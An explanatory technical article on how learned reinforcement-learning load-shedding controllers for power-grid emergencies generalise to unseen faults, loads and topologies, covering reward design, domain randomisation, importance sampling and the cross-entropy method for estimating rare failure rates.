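# How learned grid emergency controllers perform on faults and conditions absent from their training

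## What does a learned emergency controller do, and in what ways can a situation be new to it?

An emergency controller is an automatic system that acts within seconds of a disturbance to keep a power grid stable. It usually does this by load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers' demand to save the rest of the grid. Most load-shedding controllers in service follow fixed rules that engineers set in advance. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been training neural networks to control load shedding instead. They connect a neural network to a simulated grid, repeatedly simulate short circuits, and adjust the network until it restores the voltage while shedding little load. This method is called reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns measurements into control actions.

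A real grid can produce far more situations than any training run covers, so a deployed controller will eventually act in one that nobody simulated. How new that situation is to the controller depends on what it measures, what it can switch, and how its training scored the result.

### From short circuit to stalled motors

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage at nearby buses, the grid nodes where lines, generators or loads connect. Protective relays isolate the damaged part, and the voltage normally returns to its nominal value within a second. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Commercial 3-Phase Rooftop Air Conditioner Test Report* (2015) describes exceptions, mostly in summer, in which the voltage stays low after the fault is gone.

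The cause is the compressor motor in home air conditioners. Laboratory tests in Southern California Edison's *Residential Air Conditioner with VFD Test Report* (2015) showed that these motors typically stall at 60% to 70% of nominal voltage, normally within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second on a 60-hertz grid. The switches that would disconnect them open only at 53%, so between those levels a stalled motor can stay connected and draw heavy current. Much of that current carries reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields without doing useful work, and a large reactive demand lowers the voltage further. James and Kueck (2015), in *Commercial Building Motor Protection Response Report*, call this a vicious circle, in which low voltage stalls the motors and they then keep the voltage low. Engineers call the result fault-induced delayed voltage recovery, which lasts for several seconds.

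The danger these events pose varies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reporting on a US research initiative, describes them as common on local distribution systems but generally not a significant threat to the bulk transmission grid. However, the *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, lists low-voltage episodes that tripped generators and contributed to cascading failures.

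Planners judge a recovery by a voltage recovery criterion, a set of levels that the voltage must regain by specified times after a fault is cleared. Most studies of learned controllers take theirs from the 2009 planning criteria of Exelon, a US utility company. It requires at least 0.8 per unit (p.u., here the fraction of nominal voltage) within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds. NERC warns that no such criterion suits every system. It adds that some may have unintentionally become too strict, because newer load models include stalling motors and so show slower recoveries than older ones. A "failure" in the simulated tests therefore means that the voltage did not meet one company's planning criterion, which may or may not be the start of a blackout.

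### The two conventional methods

The industry's standard defence is the under-voltage load-shedding relay, a device at a substation that disconnects a fixed block of load when the local voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) explains that conventional schemes for low frequency also drop predefined blocks below a threshold. Under-voltage relays act fast but do not coordinate with one another, so one substation may shed load when shedding at another would have helped more.

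Relays are the baseline that learned controllers most often beat, so the relay settings matter. *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses relays with three stages, each of which sheds 20% of the bus's pre-fault load. The first trips after 0.33 seconds below 0.70 p.u., the second after 0.5 seconds below 0.80, and the third after 1.5 seconds below 0.90. These settings make the relays fairly easy to outperform on the recovery criterion. The criterion allows 0.33 seconds to regain 0.8 p.u., but the relays wait 0.5 seconds before acting on a voltage below that level. A voltage that settles at 0.92 p.u. also trips no stage, although it permanently violates the criterion.

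Model predictive control (MPC) is the stronger competitor to a learned controller. At each step, it uses a mathematical model of the grid to predict the next few seconds under different shedding plans. It selects the plan that sheds the least load while keeping voltages within limits, applies that plan's first action, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. With a good model, the result is close to optimal, so MPC is a useful benchmark, but it is slow. On a simulated 300-bus grid, Huang and colleagues found that MPC needed 63.31 seconds of computing for an eight-second event, while their neural network needed 0.72 seconds.

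MPC's other weakness is that an inaccurate model produces poor plans. Researchers often call the learned alternative "model-free" for this reason, but the label is accurate only while the policy is running, because the policy learned its behaviour in a simulator, which is also a model of the grid.

### The control task

Most work on learned voltage control goes back to a formulation in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The paper formulates the problem as a Markov decision process, a sequence of steps in which a controller receives observations, takes an action, and collects a reward that depends on both.

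The controller observes the voltage at each monitored bus and the fraction of load still connected at each bus where it can shed load. On the 300-bus grid, these are 154 voltages and 46 load fractions. One snapshot cannot show whether a voltage is rising or falling, so the 2019 policy receives the last ten snapshots together, while its successors on the larger grid use a network with an internal memory. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two kinds of observation.

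The controller chooses how much load to shed at each controllable bus. In the 2019 version, it sheds either nothing or 20% of the bus's initial load; from 2020, it can shed any share from 0 to 20%. It decides every 0.1 seconds, so it could black out a whole bus in half a second. By contrast, the controller in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) sheds load in steps of 10% and decides once per second, so it has far fewer chances to correct itself.

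At each step *t* the reward is

r(t) = c₁ · Σᵢ ΔVᵢ(t) − c₂ · Σⱼ ΔPⱼ(t) − c₃ · u(t)

The first term adds up the voltage shortfalls across the monitored buses. For each bus *i*, ΔVᵢ is the voltage minus the required level at that moment, or zero if the voltage is high enough. The recovery criterion sets the required level, which is 0.7 p.u. for the first 0.33 seconds after the fault clears. The second term penalizes the load ΔPⱼ shed at each bus *j* during the step. The third is a small penalty for pointless actions, such as shedding at a bus that has no load left or while the grid is operating normally. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the trade-off between low voltage and lost load. Huang and colleagues used 260, 150 and 3 on their 39-bus grid after a partly manual search, and they describe the tuning as a challenge.

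If any bus is still below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after fault clearance, a penalty of −1,000 on the 39-bus grid or −10,000 on the 300-bus grid replaces the formula's reward for that step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole episode.

The reward does not increase when voltage rises further above the curve, so the best policy sheds as little load as possible and brings each bus just above it. This makes economic sense but leaves little margin if the grid responds differently from the simulator.

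### One episode

Huang and colleagues describe a 2019 test case on a modified version of the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test network. The controller can shed load at buses 4, 7 and 18, where air-conditioner motors make up half of the load. In training, the short circuits struck bus 4, 15 or 21 and lasted at most 0.08 seconds. In this test, a short circuit strikes bus 3 for 0.1 seconds, and every load is 20% above its training level. The researchers also raised by 10% both the voltage below which a motor stalls and the time it must stay below that voltage to stall, and they added 1% random noise to the measurements.

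The voltage collapses during the fault, and the motors stall. The fault then clears, but the voltage at the three load buses stays low. Ten times a second, the policy reads its latest measurements and decides whether to shed load at each of the three buses, which gives it eight possible combinations. It sheds load at every bus except bus 4, and all three voltages rise back above the recovery curve in time.

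The researchers ran the same fault with the conventional methods. The relays cut 120 megawatts at bus 4, 60% of the load there, but had not restored the three voltages three seconds after the fault cleared. MPC succeeded but shed more load than the policy did at buses 7 and 18, because its internal model had the old stall settings. The total rewards were −1,271.61 for the policy, −1,548.14 for MPC and −3,778.80 for the relays.

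### Five kinds of novelty

The policy handled a case in which the fault, the loading, the motors and the measurements all differed from its training. One successful episode proves little about how well it handles any of these differences, and a test that changes all four at once cannot show which would have hurt performance. It helps to consider them separately, along with a fifth difference that this episode did not include.

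A fault can be new to the controller in its location, type or duration. The operating condition, meaning the pattern of generation, load and power flow before the disturbance, can also be new. A grid operator can list or forecast both to some extent.

Load composition is harder to know. It covers the share of air-conditioner motors at a bus and the parameters that set how they stall. One motor model in the simulator represents many thousands of real machines, and nobody can measure its parameters directly. The values researchers choose differ noticeably from laboratory findings. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained with a stall voltage of 0.45 p.u. and tested with values up to 0.53, whereas the air conditioners that Southern California Edison tested typically stalled between 0.6 and 0.7.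 The value for a whole neighbourhood need not match that of a single machine, but a gap this large shows how uncertain the input is.

The fifth respect is topology, the pattern of connections among the lines, transformers and busbars in service. In the 39-bus experiments, the simulated short circuit clears itself and every line stays in service. Protection on a real grid often clears a fault by disconnecting the faulted line, so the controller has to stabilize a grid whose topology has just changed.

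Finally, noise, a failed sensor, a delay or deliberate falsification can give the controller measurements that never occurred in training, even when nothing about the grid itself is new.

The policy's only inputs are voltages and remaining load. It gets information about the fault's location, the share of motors and the state of the lines only through their effect on the voltages. Two different emergencies can therefore look much alike for the first few tenths of a second, when shedding load helps most. False measurements are a separate problem, because the voltage readings are wrong.

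Some situations are also newer to a controller than others. A test case is inside the training range if it falls between the training cases and outside if it falls beyond them. Huang and colleagues trained their 2021 policy with total load at 100%, 120% and 135% of a base level, plus one case of extra load in a single zone. A test at 107.7% is unseen but inside that range, while tests at 92.4% and 142.1% are outside it. Their training used only one set of motor parameters, so any other load composition was outside the range. The distinction is less clear for location and topology, because bus numbers are labels and a network with a line missing does not lie between two others. For these, the best one can do is compare how strongly the new fault or network changes the voltages with how strongly those in training did.

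Even within the range of its training conditions, a policy can meet an abrupt change, because grids have thresholds, such as the point at which a motor stalls. In a separate experiment with a braking resistor on a four-generator grid, Huang and colleagues found that without control the system survived short circuits of up to 0.583 seconds and lost stability after longer ones. They drew their training faults from between 0.581 and 0.585 seconds to cover both outcomes. A policy trained only on faults from one side of the threshold would not have seen what happens on the other.

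### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of what novelty costs is the generalisation gap: the policy's expected reward on the training distribution minus its expected reward on the test distribution. If R(π, s) is the total reward of policy π in scenario s, then

gap(π) = E[R(π, s)], s from training − E[R(π, s)], s from test

A positive gap means that the policy does worse on the new cases, but part of the gap may come from harder cases rather than poor generalisation. Longer faults and heavier loads reduce the reward under any controller, even a perfect one. To separate the two causes, a study needs a reference on the same test cases, such as MPC with an accurate model or a second policy trained on the test conditions. Instead of the gap, the Huang studies report the difference in reward between the policy and a baseline for every test case, which shows which controller did better but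 not how much reward the policy lost because the conditions were new to it.

A second difficulty, which matters more for a safety device, is that averages can hide rare failures. Suppose a policy scores −1,000 in every training episode on the 300-bus grid and is then tested on 1,000 new cases. In 994 of them the faults are a little milder and it scores −880. In the other six the voltage fails to recover and it scores −21,000, close to what the relays received in one failed episode of the 2020 study. The test average is −1,000.72, less than one point below the training average, so by that measure the policy has generalised almost perfectly.

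Researchers choose the size of the penalty, which determines how visible such failures are. In the 39-bus episode above, a fully successful recovery scored −1,271.61, so a single penalty of 1,000 would hardly stand out in an average. A count of failed recoveries, with the worst cases listed, does not depend on the penalty and is more useful to an operator.

### Domain randomisation

The standard way to prepare a policy for new situations is domain randomisation, which grid researchers adopted from robotics. The policy trains on many simulated grids, with the fault, the loading or the motor parameters varied at random between episodes. Because the case keeps changing, the policy cannot memorise a response to one and has to find a rule that works across all of them. The method needs no extra components once the policy is in service. Designers can also use it to cover conditions that would otherwise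 be new to the policy, such as loads at 140%, by including them in the training sample.

Training maximises the controller's average reward over the sampled cases, so a case that is never sampled has no weight. Two policies may score equally well in training but behave quite differently at 160% load, and training gives no reason to prefer the better one. For conditions between the sampled ones, a smooth function could plausibly give sensible answers, except near thresholds. Outside the sampled range, the policy's output depends on how the network extrapolates, which nobody chose and which was never tested in training. Huang and colleagues make this criticism of earlier grid controllers, which they say relied on an "unwarranted generalization capability" of neural networks.

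Sampling training conditions more widely helps only up to a point. A single policy that must handle both light and heavy loading, and both few and many motors, without directly measuring which situation it is in, will tend towards a compromise that sheds too much load in mild cases and too little in severe ones. Someone must also choose the sampling ranges, which means deciding in advance what kinds of unexpected conditions might occur on the grid.

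## How are training faults chosen, and how can rare ones be given enough weight?

In the 2019 experiments, a policy made about a million decisions during training, but all of them concerned the same few faults, which the simulator replayed thousands of times. For the braking-resistor task, Huang and colleagues put every training fault at a single bus and varied the duration only from 0.581 to 0.585 seconds, a range of two simulator time steps.

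The load-shedding policy for the 39-bus grid trained on faults at three buses with three durations, one of which was zero. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, kept the same buses and used durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. This gives nine scenarios but only seven different simulations, because the three zero-duration scenarios all simulate the grid without a fault. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) also uses a fixed training set of nine fault scenarios on this grid.

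Training sets for larger grids are not much bigger. The 2021 policy for the 300-bus grid trained on 18 contingencies under each of four loading cases, or 72 combinations. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* also used a 300-bus grid and tested its policy on 27 fault buses left out of training. Even a long training run can have little variety. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes 10,000 training episodes on a 14-bus grid, each starting with one of the same four line outages.

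A real grid can face far more contingencies than the 18 in the 2021 study. Planning rules require it to withstand the loss of any single critical component, and large blackouts often involve more than one. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) uses a 240-bus model of the western North American grid with 329 lines, which gives 329 single-line outages and 53,956 possible pairs. A 300-bus grid should have at least as many. There are about 3,000 times as many pairs as contingencies in the 2021 study, even before varying the fault duration or loading.

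The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many of those outages lower the voltages in much the same way. A policy whose only inputs are voltages and remaining load does not need to train on each one. Eighteen well-chosen contingencies might cover most of what can happen, which even 18,000 badly chosen ones might fail to do.

### Faults with nothing to teach

Some faults add almost nothing to training, and the reason is easiest to see in the method that Vu and colleagues used, augmented random search. In each round, the algorithm makes a small random change δ to the weights θ of the neural network. It then makes the opposite change in a second copy, runs both copies on a sample of faults, and compares their average rewards R̄⁺ and R̄⁻. After trying many such changes it keeps the *b* most successful ones and updates the network:

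θ(new) = θ + (α / bσ) · Σᵢ (R̄ᵢ⁺ − R̄ᵢ⁻) · δᵢ

Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The direction of the update depends only on the differences in reward between the two copies. A fault on which both copies earn the same reward does not affect that direction, although it takes as long to simulate as any other.

This happens when the grid recovers without help. Once the policy has learned to leave such a fault alone, both copies do nothing and score the same. Such faults are common. Huang and colleagues built 960 test cases for the 39-bus grid from 30 fault locations, four durations, four load levels and two sets of motor parameters, and only 462 of them needed any load shedding. In a training set built the same way, about half the simulations would be of cases that need no action.

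It also happens when no action can save the grid. In that case, from the fourth second after the fault is cleared, the fixed penalty replaces the rest of the reward, including the deduction for shed load, so good and bad actions score alike for most of the episode.

A training set still needs some harmless cases, since a policy trained only on emergencies would not learn to refrain from acting. Huang and colleagues included the zero-duration faults so that training would cover the grid both with and without delayed voltage recovery. Researchers choose the remaining cases mostly by judgement, looking for faults that are severe but recoverable. Vu and colleagues chose "relatively severe faults" because ordinary augmented random search had already handled many milder contingencies. Their longest fault lasted 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds in the 2019 training set.

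Severity also depends on the type of fault. The braking experiments used short circuits across all three phases of the line, the most severe kind. But single-phase faults make up 70% to 80% of all transmission disturbances, according to *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025).

Vu and colleagues do not describe any check that their faults were recoverable. A simple check would be to simulate each candidate fault twice, once without control and once with the most shedding the controller can order. A fault worth training on fails the recovery criterion in the first run and meets it in the second. Two simulations per fault would add little computation, since training will replay each fault thousands of times.

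Choosing faults by severity, however, produces a training set that does not reflect how often each fault occurs, so a policy's average score on that set does not show how often the policy would fail in service.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Suppose that an operator wants to know how often a finished controller fails. Write *x* for a fault, p(x) for the probability that the next fault on the real grid is *x*, and I(x) for an indicator that is 1 if the controller fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

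μ = Σₓ I(x) · p(x)

The simplest way to estimate μ is to draw *n* faults from p, simulate them and calculate the share that end in failure. The relative standard error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of the true rate, is √((1 − μ)/(nμ)), which grows without limit as failures become rarer.

Importance sampling draws the faults from a different distribution q, in which dangerous faults are common, and then corrects for the distortion. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

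μ = Σₓ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x)

This is an average over faults drawn from q, in which each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimator is therefore

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σₖ I(xₖ) · w(xₖ), with x₁, …, xₙ drawn from q

If q produces a certain fault 100 times as often as p does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/100. The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every fault that can occur and make the controller fail. Since nobody knows in advance which faults those are, q has to be above zero wherever p is.

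Sometimes the device that should isolate a fault does not act, and a slower backup has to clear it. In an invented example, suppose these delayed-clearance faults make up 0.5% of all faults, and the controller fails on 20% of them and on no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.1%.

With 1,000 plain samples, the operator should expect one failure. The relative standard error is √(0.999/1), or about 100%, and the operator has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the controller is perfect.

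If the operator instead draws half of the 1,000 samples from delayed-clearance faults, each of those gets the weight 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and each ordinary fault gets 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. About 100 samples will end in failure, and the expected estimate is 0.1 × 0.01, which is again 0.1%. The variance of a single sample is 0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000009, so its standard deviation is 0.003. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.000095, or 9.5% of the true rate.

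Plain sampling would need 111,000 simulations for the same precision. The 39-bus training run of 2019 took 21 hours to simulate 1.2 million steps of 0.1 seconds each. At that speed, 1,000 ten-second episodes would take less than two hours, and 111,000 would take eight days.

Drawing every sample from the delayed-clearance faults would cut the error further, to 6.3%, but the estimate would miss any failures on ordinary faults. If the controller also fails on one ordinary fault in 2,000, which nobody suspects, the true failure rate is 0.15%, while the estimate stays at 0.1% however many samples the operator adds.

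The half-and-half design offers only partial protection. It includes about 500 ordinary faults, with a 22% chance that at least one reveals the unsuspected weakness. A single such failure would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, roughly tripling it. If none occurs, the operator gets an estimate that is too low, with a misleadingly small calculated error. The calculated error of importance sampling is reliable only when q gives enough samples to every important way of failing, which makes q difficult to choose.

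### The cross-entropy method

In the example, someone already knew that delayed clearance was dangerous. The cross-entropy method instead finds dangerous faults by trial, starting from a broad guess at q and repeatedly shifting it towards the faults that turn out worst. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a 118-bus test grid with 177 lines, looking for single-phase faults that overload another line or transformer in the seconds afterwards.

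1. Start with a q that picks each line with equal probability and draws fault durations with a mean of 1 second. The assumed natural mean is 0.1 seconds, so long faults are heavily over-represented from the start.
2. Draw 200 faults from q, simulate them, and score each by its total overload time, which is the number of seconds that each monitored line spends above its limit, added up over the lines.
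3. Keep the 20 faults with the highest scores.
4. Fit q to these 20. A line's new probability is its share among them, and the new mean duration is their average duration. To avoid overreacting to a small sample, move only a tenth of the way from the old values to the new ones.
5. After 15 rounds, freeze q, draw a fresh batch of faults from it, and estimate the probability of a long overload with the weights p/q.

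The name comes from step 4. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution matches another, and choosing the q that makes the worst faults most likely is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between q and those faults.

Moving only a tenth of the way also keeps any line's probability from dropping to near zero. Even a line that never appears among the worst 20 keeps about a fifth (0.9¹⁵) of its starting probability, so q still covers p. The weights can become very small. If q picks a certain line ten times as often as the natural distribution does and draws fault durations with a mean of 0.5 seconds, a 0.6-second fault on that line counts for about 1/240 of a plain sample.

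Almada and colleagues published results for a 32-bus model of the Israeli transmission grid in 2025 and for the 118-bus and 240-bus grids in 2026. The table gives their results for the rarest event they tested, a total overload time of more than ten seconds. The simulation counts for the two larger grids include the rounds that adapt q, but the 2025 paper does not make clear whether its count does.

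| Grid | Estimated probability (cross-entropy / plain) | Simulations (cross-entropy / plain) | Plain runtime as a multiple of cross-entropy runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli grid, 32 buses | 0.042% / 0.041% | 10,000 / 50,000 | 5.4 |
| 118 buses | 0.212% / 0.212% | 15,500 / 50,000 | 3.8 |
| 240 buses | 0.272% / 0.290% | 160,000 / 300,000 | 2.0 |

These savings are far smaller than the factor of 111 in the invented example. On the 240-bus grid, the advantage also shrank as the event became rarer, from a factor of 5.0 for any overload to 2.0 for more than ten seconds of overload. Importance sampling should instead help more as events become rarer. Almada and colleagues explain that the adaptation always targets the highest scores, whatever threshold the final estimate uses, so its benefit varies with the threshold. At the ten-second threshold, each cross-entropy sample was less informative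 than a plain one. The method saved time by running fewer samples, which made the estimate less precise. The calculation still took almost eight hours, too long for control-room operators who want updated results as conditions change.

The 118-bus results need more caution. Almada and colleagues warn that their tables do not show equal precision for the two methods. They also point out that some plain-sampling figures for the model without random noise cannot come from simply counting failures. One is a probability of 0.00000189 from 50,000 samples, although a single failure would give 0.00002. Removing the noise lowered the estimated probability of a ten-second overload about a thousandfold. The exact ratio is unreliable because of the problem with the noise-free figures, but the choice of grid model evidently mattered far more than the choice of sampling method.

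All three papers estimate risk on simulated grids that contain no emergency controller. Their equations hold every voltage magnitude constant, so they cannot represent stalled motors or delayed voltage recovery. To use the method on a learned load-shedding policy, a researcher would run the policy in a full voltage simulation and replace overload time with, for example, the total time that buses spend below the recovery curve.

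The search might work less well for motor stalling, because it relies on near misses scoring higher than harmless faults to guide where it looks next. Stalling is abrupt, so a fault slightly too short to stall the motors may score no higher than a harmless one.

### When the ways of failing are known

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, avoid the search. Their method estimates the probability that at least one of many possible failures happens, when the probability of each is known. In their application, each failure is an excessive phase difference between two connected buses, meaning the alternating voltages at the two ends of a line are too far out of step.

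Adding up the individual probabilities P₁, …, P_J gives an upper limit μ̄, which is too high because some failures occur together and the sum counts them more than once. The sampler corrects for this. It picks one failure *j* with probability Pⱼ/μ̄, draws a random state of the grid in which *j* definitely occurs, and counts how many of the *J* failures that state contains. Calling this count S, the estimate is

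μ̂ = μ̄ · (average of 1/S)

Suppose two lines each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so μ̄ is two in a million. If both lines fail in half of the samples, the average of 1/S is 0.75 and the estimate is 1.5 in a million. This is correct because the chance of both failing together is 0.5 in a million, and μ̄ counts it twice.

Every sample contains a failure, and the largest weight is at most *J* times the smallest. Owen and colleagues prove that the variance is at most μ(μ̄ − μ)/n. On a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses and 5,772 phase limits, they estimated a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ with a relative standard error of 0.24%, using 10,000 samples, a number with which plain sampling would almost certainly have found no failures.

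The method assumes that power flow is linear and that random variations in supply and demand follow a normal distribution. These strong assumptions make it possible to calculate each Pⱼ and to draw states that contain a chosen failure. Nobody can do this for a neural network controlling a grid full of stalling motors, because no formula describes the set of faults on which it fails. The method also models random power injections rather than short circuits and, like the cross-entropy studies, measures risk without training anything. It is most useful for the parts of the problem that have a formula, such as finding which pre-fault conditions already leave the grid close to its limits.

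### What the weights do in training

Designers can apply the same correction to training, because a policy's average reward over natural faults equals the average of w(x) times its reward over faults drawn from q. They could draw half of the training episodes from delayed-clearance faults, then multiply the rewards for those faults by 0.01 and the rewards for ordinary faults by 1.99, without changing the best possible policy.

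Altering the sample would make training steadier. A batch of 100 naturally drawn faults has a 61% chance of containing none with delayed clearance, so most updates would not account for these faults and an occasional one would overcorrect for them. Every batch of 100 from the altered sample contains about 50.

Importance sampling provides enough examples of rare faults to learn from, but the weights keep each fault's contribution proportional to its natural frequency. Training will therefore sacrifice performance on rare cases, such as delayed-clearance faults, if that improves the policy's average. The reward determines how much a poor outcome in those cases counts.

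If half of the sample is delayed-clearance faults and the weights are dropped, each of these faults counts 199 times as much, relative to an ordinary fault, as it does on the real grid. Training then optimises the policy for a grid where half of all faults have delayed clearance.

Suppose that shedding load early disconnects 100 megawatts and prevents the loss of 5,000 megawatts if clearance is delayed, but the policy must decide before it can tell whether clearance will be delayed. If 5 of every 1,000 natural faults have delayed clearance, always shedding early disconnects 100,000 megawatts over those 1,000 faults and saves only 25,000. In the unweighted training sample, 500 of every 1,000 faults have delayed clearance, so the same rule appears to save 2.5 million megawatts while still disconnecting 100,000. The policy will learn to shed early in every fault, and in service it will disconnect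 customers unnecessarily in 995 of every 1,000 faults.

The distortion is much smaller when the policy can tell the faults apart. If a delayed clearance shows in the voltage early enough to act on, a sufficiently flexible neural network can shed load in those cases and avoid shedding it in the others, so the mix of training cases matters less.

An operator might well accept some unnecessary load shedding to avoid a blackout. It would then be clearer to express that preference by raising the penalty for failure in the reward, where others can see and debate it, than to leave it implicit in the choice of training faults.

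Existing controllers already weight faults implicitly. The algorithm of Vu and colleagues takes a plain average over its sampled faults, so a 0.28-second short circuit counts as much as a 0.15-second one, and a third of the scenarios have no fault. None of these proportions comes from fault records, which proper weighting would require. Even the risk studies had to assume their fault probabilities. Almada and colleagues treated every line as equally likely to fail and did not fit their distribution of fault durations to data.

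### Training that favours hard cases

Designers who do want the policy to concentrate on bad outcomes have several ways to ask for it. A tail-risk objective replaces the average reward with the average over the worst episodes. The usual version is conditional value at risk:

CVaR(α) = E[R | R ≤ v(α)]

where v(α) is the reward that only a share α of episodes fall below. With α at 1%, the failures in the example above would make up a tenth of the cases that count instead of a thousandth. But the objective ignores the other 99% of episodes, so it does not discourage needless shedding in mild faults. Designers can add the ordinary average back in to prevent that. The objective also wastes data, since a batch of 1,000 natural episodes contains only ten that matter, and this is where importance sampling would help.

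Prioritised sampling replays a fault more often if the policy has recently done badly on it. The policy always scores badly on faults from which no control action can save the grid, so these would soon dominate training. Ranking faults by the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward avoids this. MPC with an accurate model, for example, can estimate the best achievable reward.

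A curriculum starts with mild faults and gradually introduces severe ones. An untrained policy fails on every severe fault whatever small change it tries, so the results don't show which changes help. Training on milder faults first lets the policy improve gradually. The final mix of faults still determines what the finished policy is good at. Some researchers also train against an adversary that chooses which lines to cut.

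Vu and colleagues tested a method that works much like a tail-risk objective. They added to the reward a safety term multiplied by a factor λ. The term is positive when all the monitored voltages lie between the recovery curve and an upper limit of 1.5 p.u., and negative when any does not. After each training round, the algorithm doubles λ if any simulated episode broke the limits and halves it if none did. A single failure therefore increases the safety term's weight for the whole policy, however well the other episodes went. Unlike the ordinary reward, the safety term continues to rise as the worst voltage climbs above the curve, which encourages the policy to keep some margin above it.

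Vu and colleagues trained one policy with the safety term and one without it on the same nine scenarios, then compared them on a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, which was in the training set. Without the term, three of the four monitored buses missed the 0.9 p.u. requirement and two missed the 0.95 p.u. requirement. With it, all four met the criterion. The policy with the safety term also did better on a 0.15-second fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set. Two faults are a small test, and the paper doesn't report how much load each policy shed. The doubling rule also means that training faults must be chosen more carefully. If the set included a fault from which no action could recover the system, the safety term's weight, λ, would double in every round that sampled that fault, and after ten such rounds it would be about 1,000 times as large.

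In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) chose their training cases by likelihood rather than severity. Their controller tries to stop cascading outages by disconnecting a line, and it has minutes rather than seconds to act. In historical records, certain groups of lines fail together more often than others, such as two, three or four lines that meet at the same bus. On the 118-bus grid, the researchers drew the initial outages from these groups, which removes most possible combinations but keeps the plausible ones.

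They also kept outages that would never have spread, because an operator cannot know at the start whether an outage will spread. To keep the policy from intervening unnecessarily in such cases, they first trained it to do nothing in every situation, then used reinforcement learning to improve it, with a small penalty for each intervention. Doing nothing remained the finished policy's most frequent action.

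In 1,000 simulated cascades on the 118-bus grid, the policy clearly reduced the number of lines lost and slightly reduced load shedding. Training also converged faster than with the standard algorithm, but that comparison tested the effects of the do-nothing start and a rule that excluded impossible actions. Zhou and colleagues did not report a comparison with a policy trained on uniformly drawn outages, so it is unknown how much their choice of training cases contributed.

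## How well do trained controllers handle faults at new places and of new lengths?

In published tests, policies trained on a handful of faults handled most of the faults left out of their training. However, many of those faults closely resembled the training faults, and simpler controllers could also handle some of them. Some policies also failed on faults they had trained on, so a failure on a new fault may not be due to its novelty.

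### One brake, ten fault locations

The braking experiment by Huang and colleagues had the narrowest training and a perfect test result. Its grid has four generators in two areas joined by a pair of lines. During a short circuit, generators cannot deliver all the power their turbines supply, so they speed up. If their rotor angles drift too far apart, they no longer turn in step and the grid becomes unstable. A 400-megawatt resistor at bus 6 can absorb power and slow them down. Ten times a second, the policy reads the speeds and rotor angles of all four generators and switches the resistor on or off.

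Every training fault occurred at bus 3 and lasted about 0.58 seconds. The grid stayed stable in all 220 test scenarios, which included faults at all ten buses, random durations between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, and various changes in loading.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the system would have stayed stable without the brake. For faults at bus 3, it did so when the fault lasted up to 0.583 seconds. If the same limit applied everywhere, about 29% of the random durations would exceed it, and only about 64 scenarios would have needed the brake. This estimate is rough because the limit varies with location and loading, but it affects how strong the evidence from the perfect score is. Zero failures in 220 independent trials would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1.4%, while zero in 64 would only rule out a rate above about 5%.

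The paper shows that the grid would have become unstable without the brake in two of the tests: a 0.7-second fault at bus 4 with every load 100 megawatts higher, and a 0.6-second fault at bus 9. The policy therefore coped with some new locations where the grid needed the brake. But an older controller, which looks up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network, also kept the grid stable in both cases, although it used the brake for longer.

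Faults at new locations may be easy to handle in this task, because a severe fault at any bus makes generators accelerate, and the policy measures all of them and has only one brake to switch. Training also covered more conditions than the narrow range of faults suggests, because the policy often took random actions that drove the generators into states the faults alone would not have produced. Load shedding is harder because the policy also has to choose where to act, and the best place can depend on where the fault was.

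### Load shedding at dozens of fault locations

The load-shedding policy in the same paper was trained on faults at buses 4, 15 and 21 of the 39-bus grid. The 960 test cases used faults at buses 1 to 30, so 27 of the 30 locations were new. The test faults lasted 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 or 0.1 seconds, and only the last duration was longer than any training fault. Every case also had a load level absent from training.

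The policy earned a higher reward than the relays in 426 (92.22%) of the 462 cases that needed load shedding. The relays did at least as well in the other 36. Huang and colleagues do not list those 36 cases, so readers cannot check whether they were mostly faults at distant buses or faults of the longest duration.

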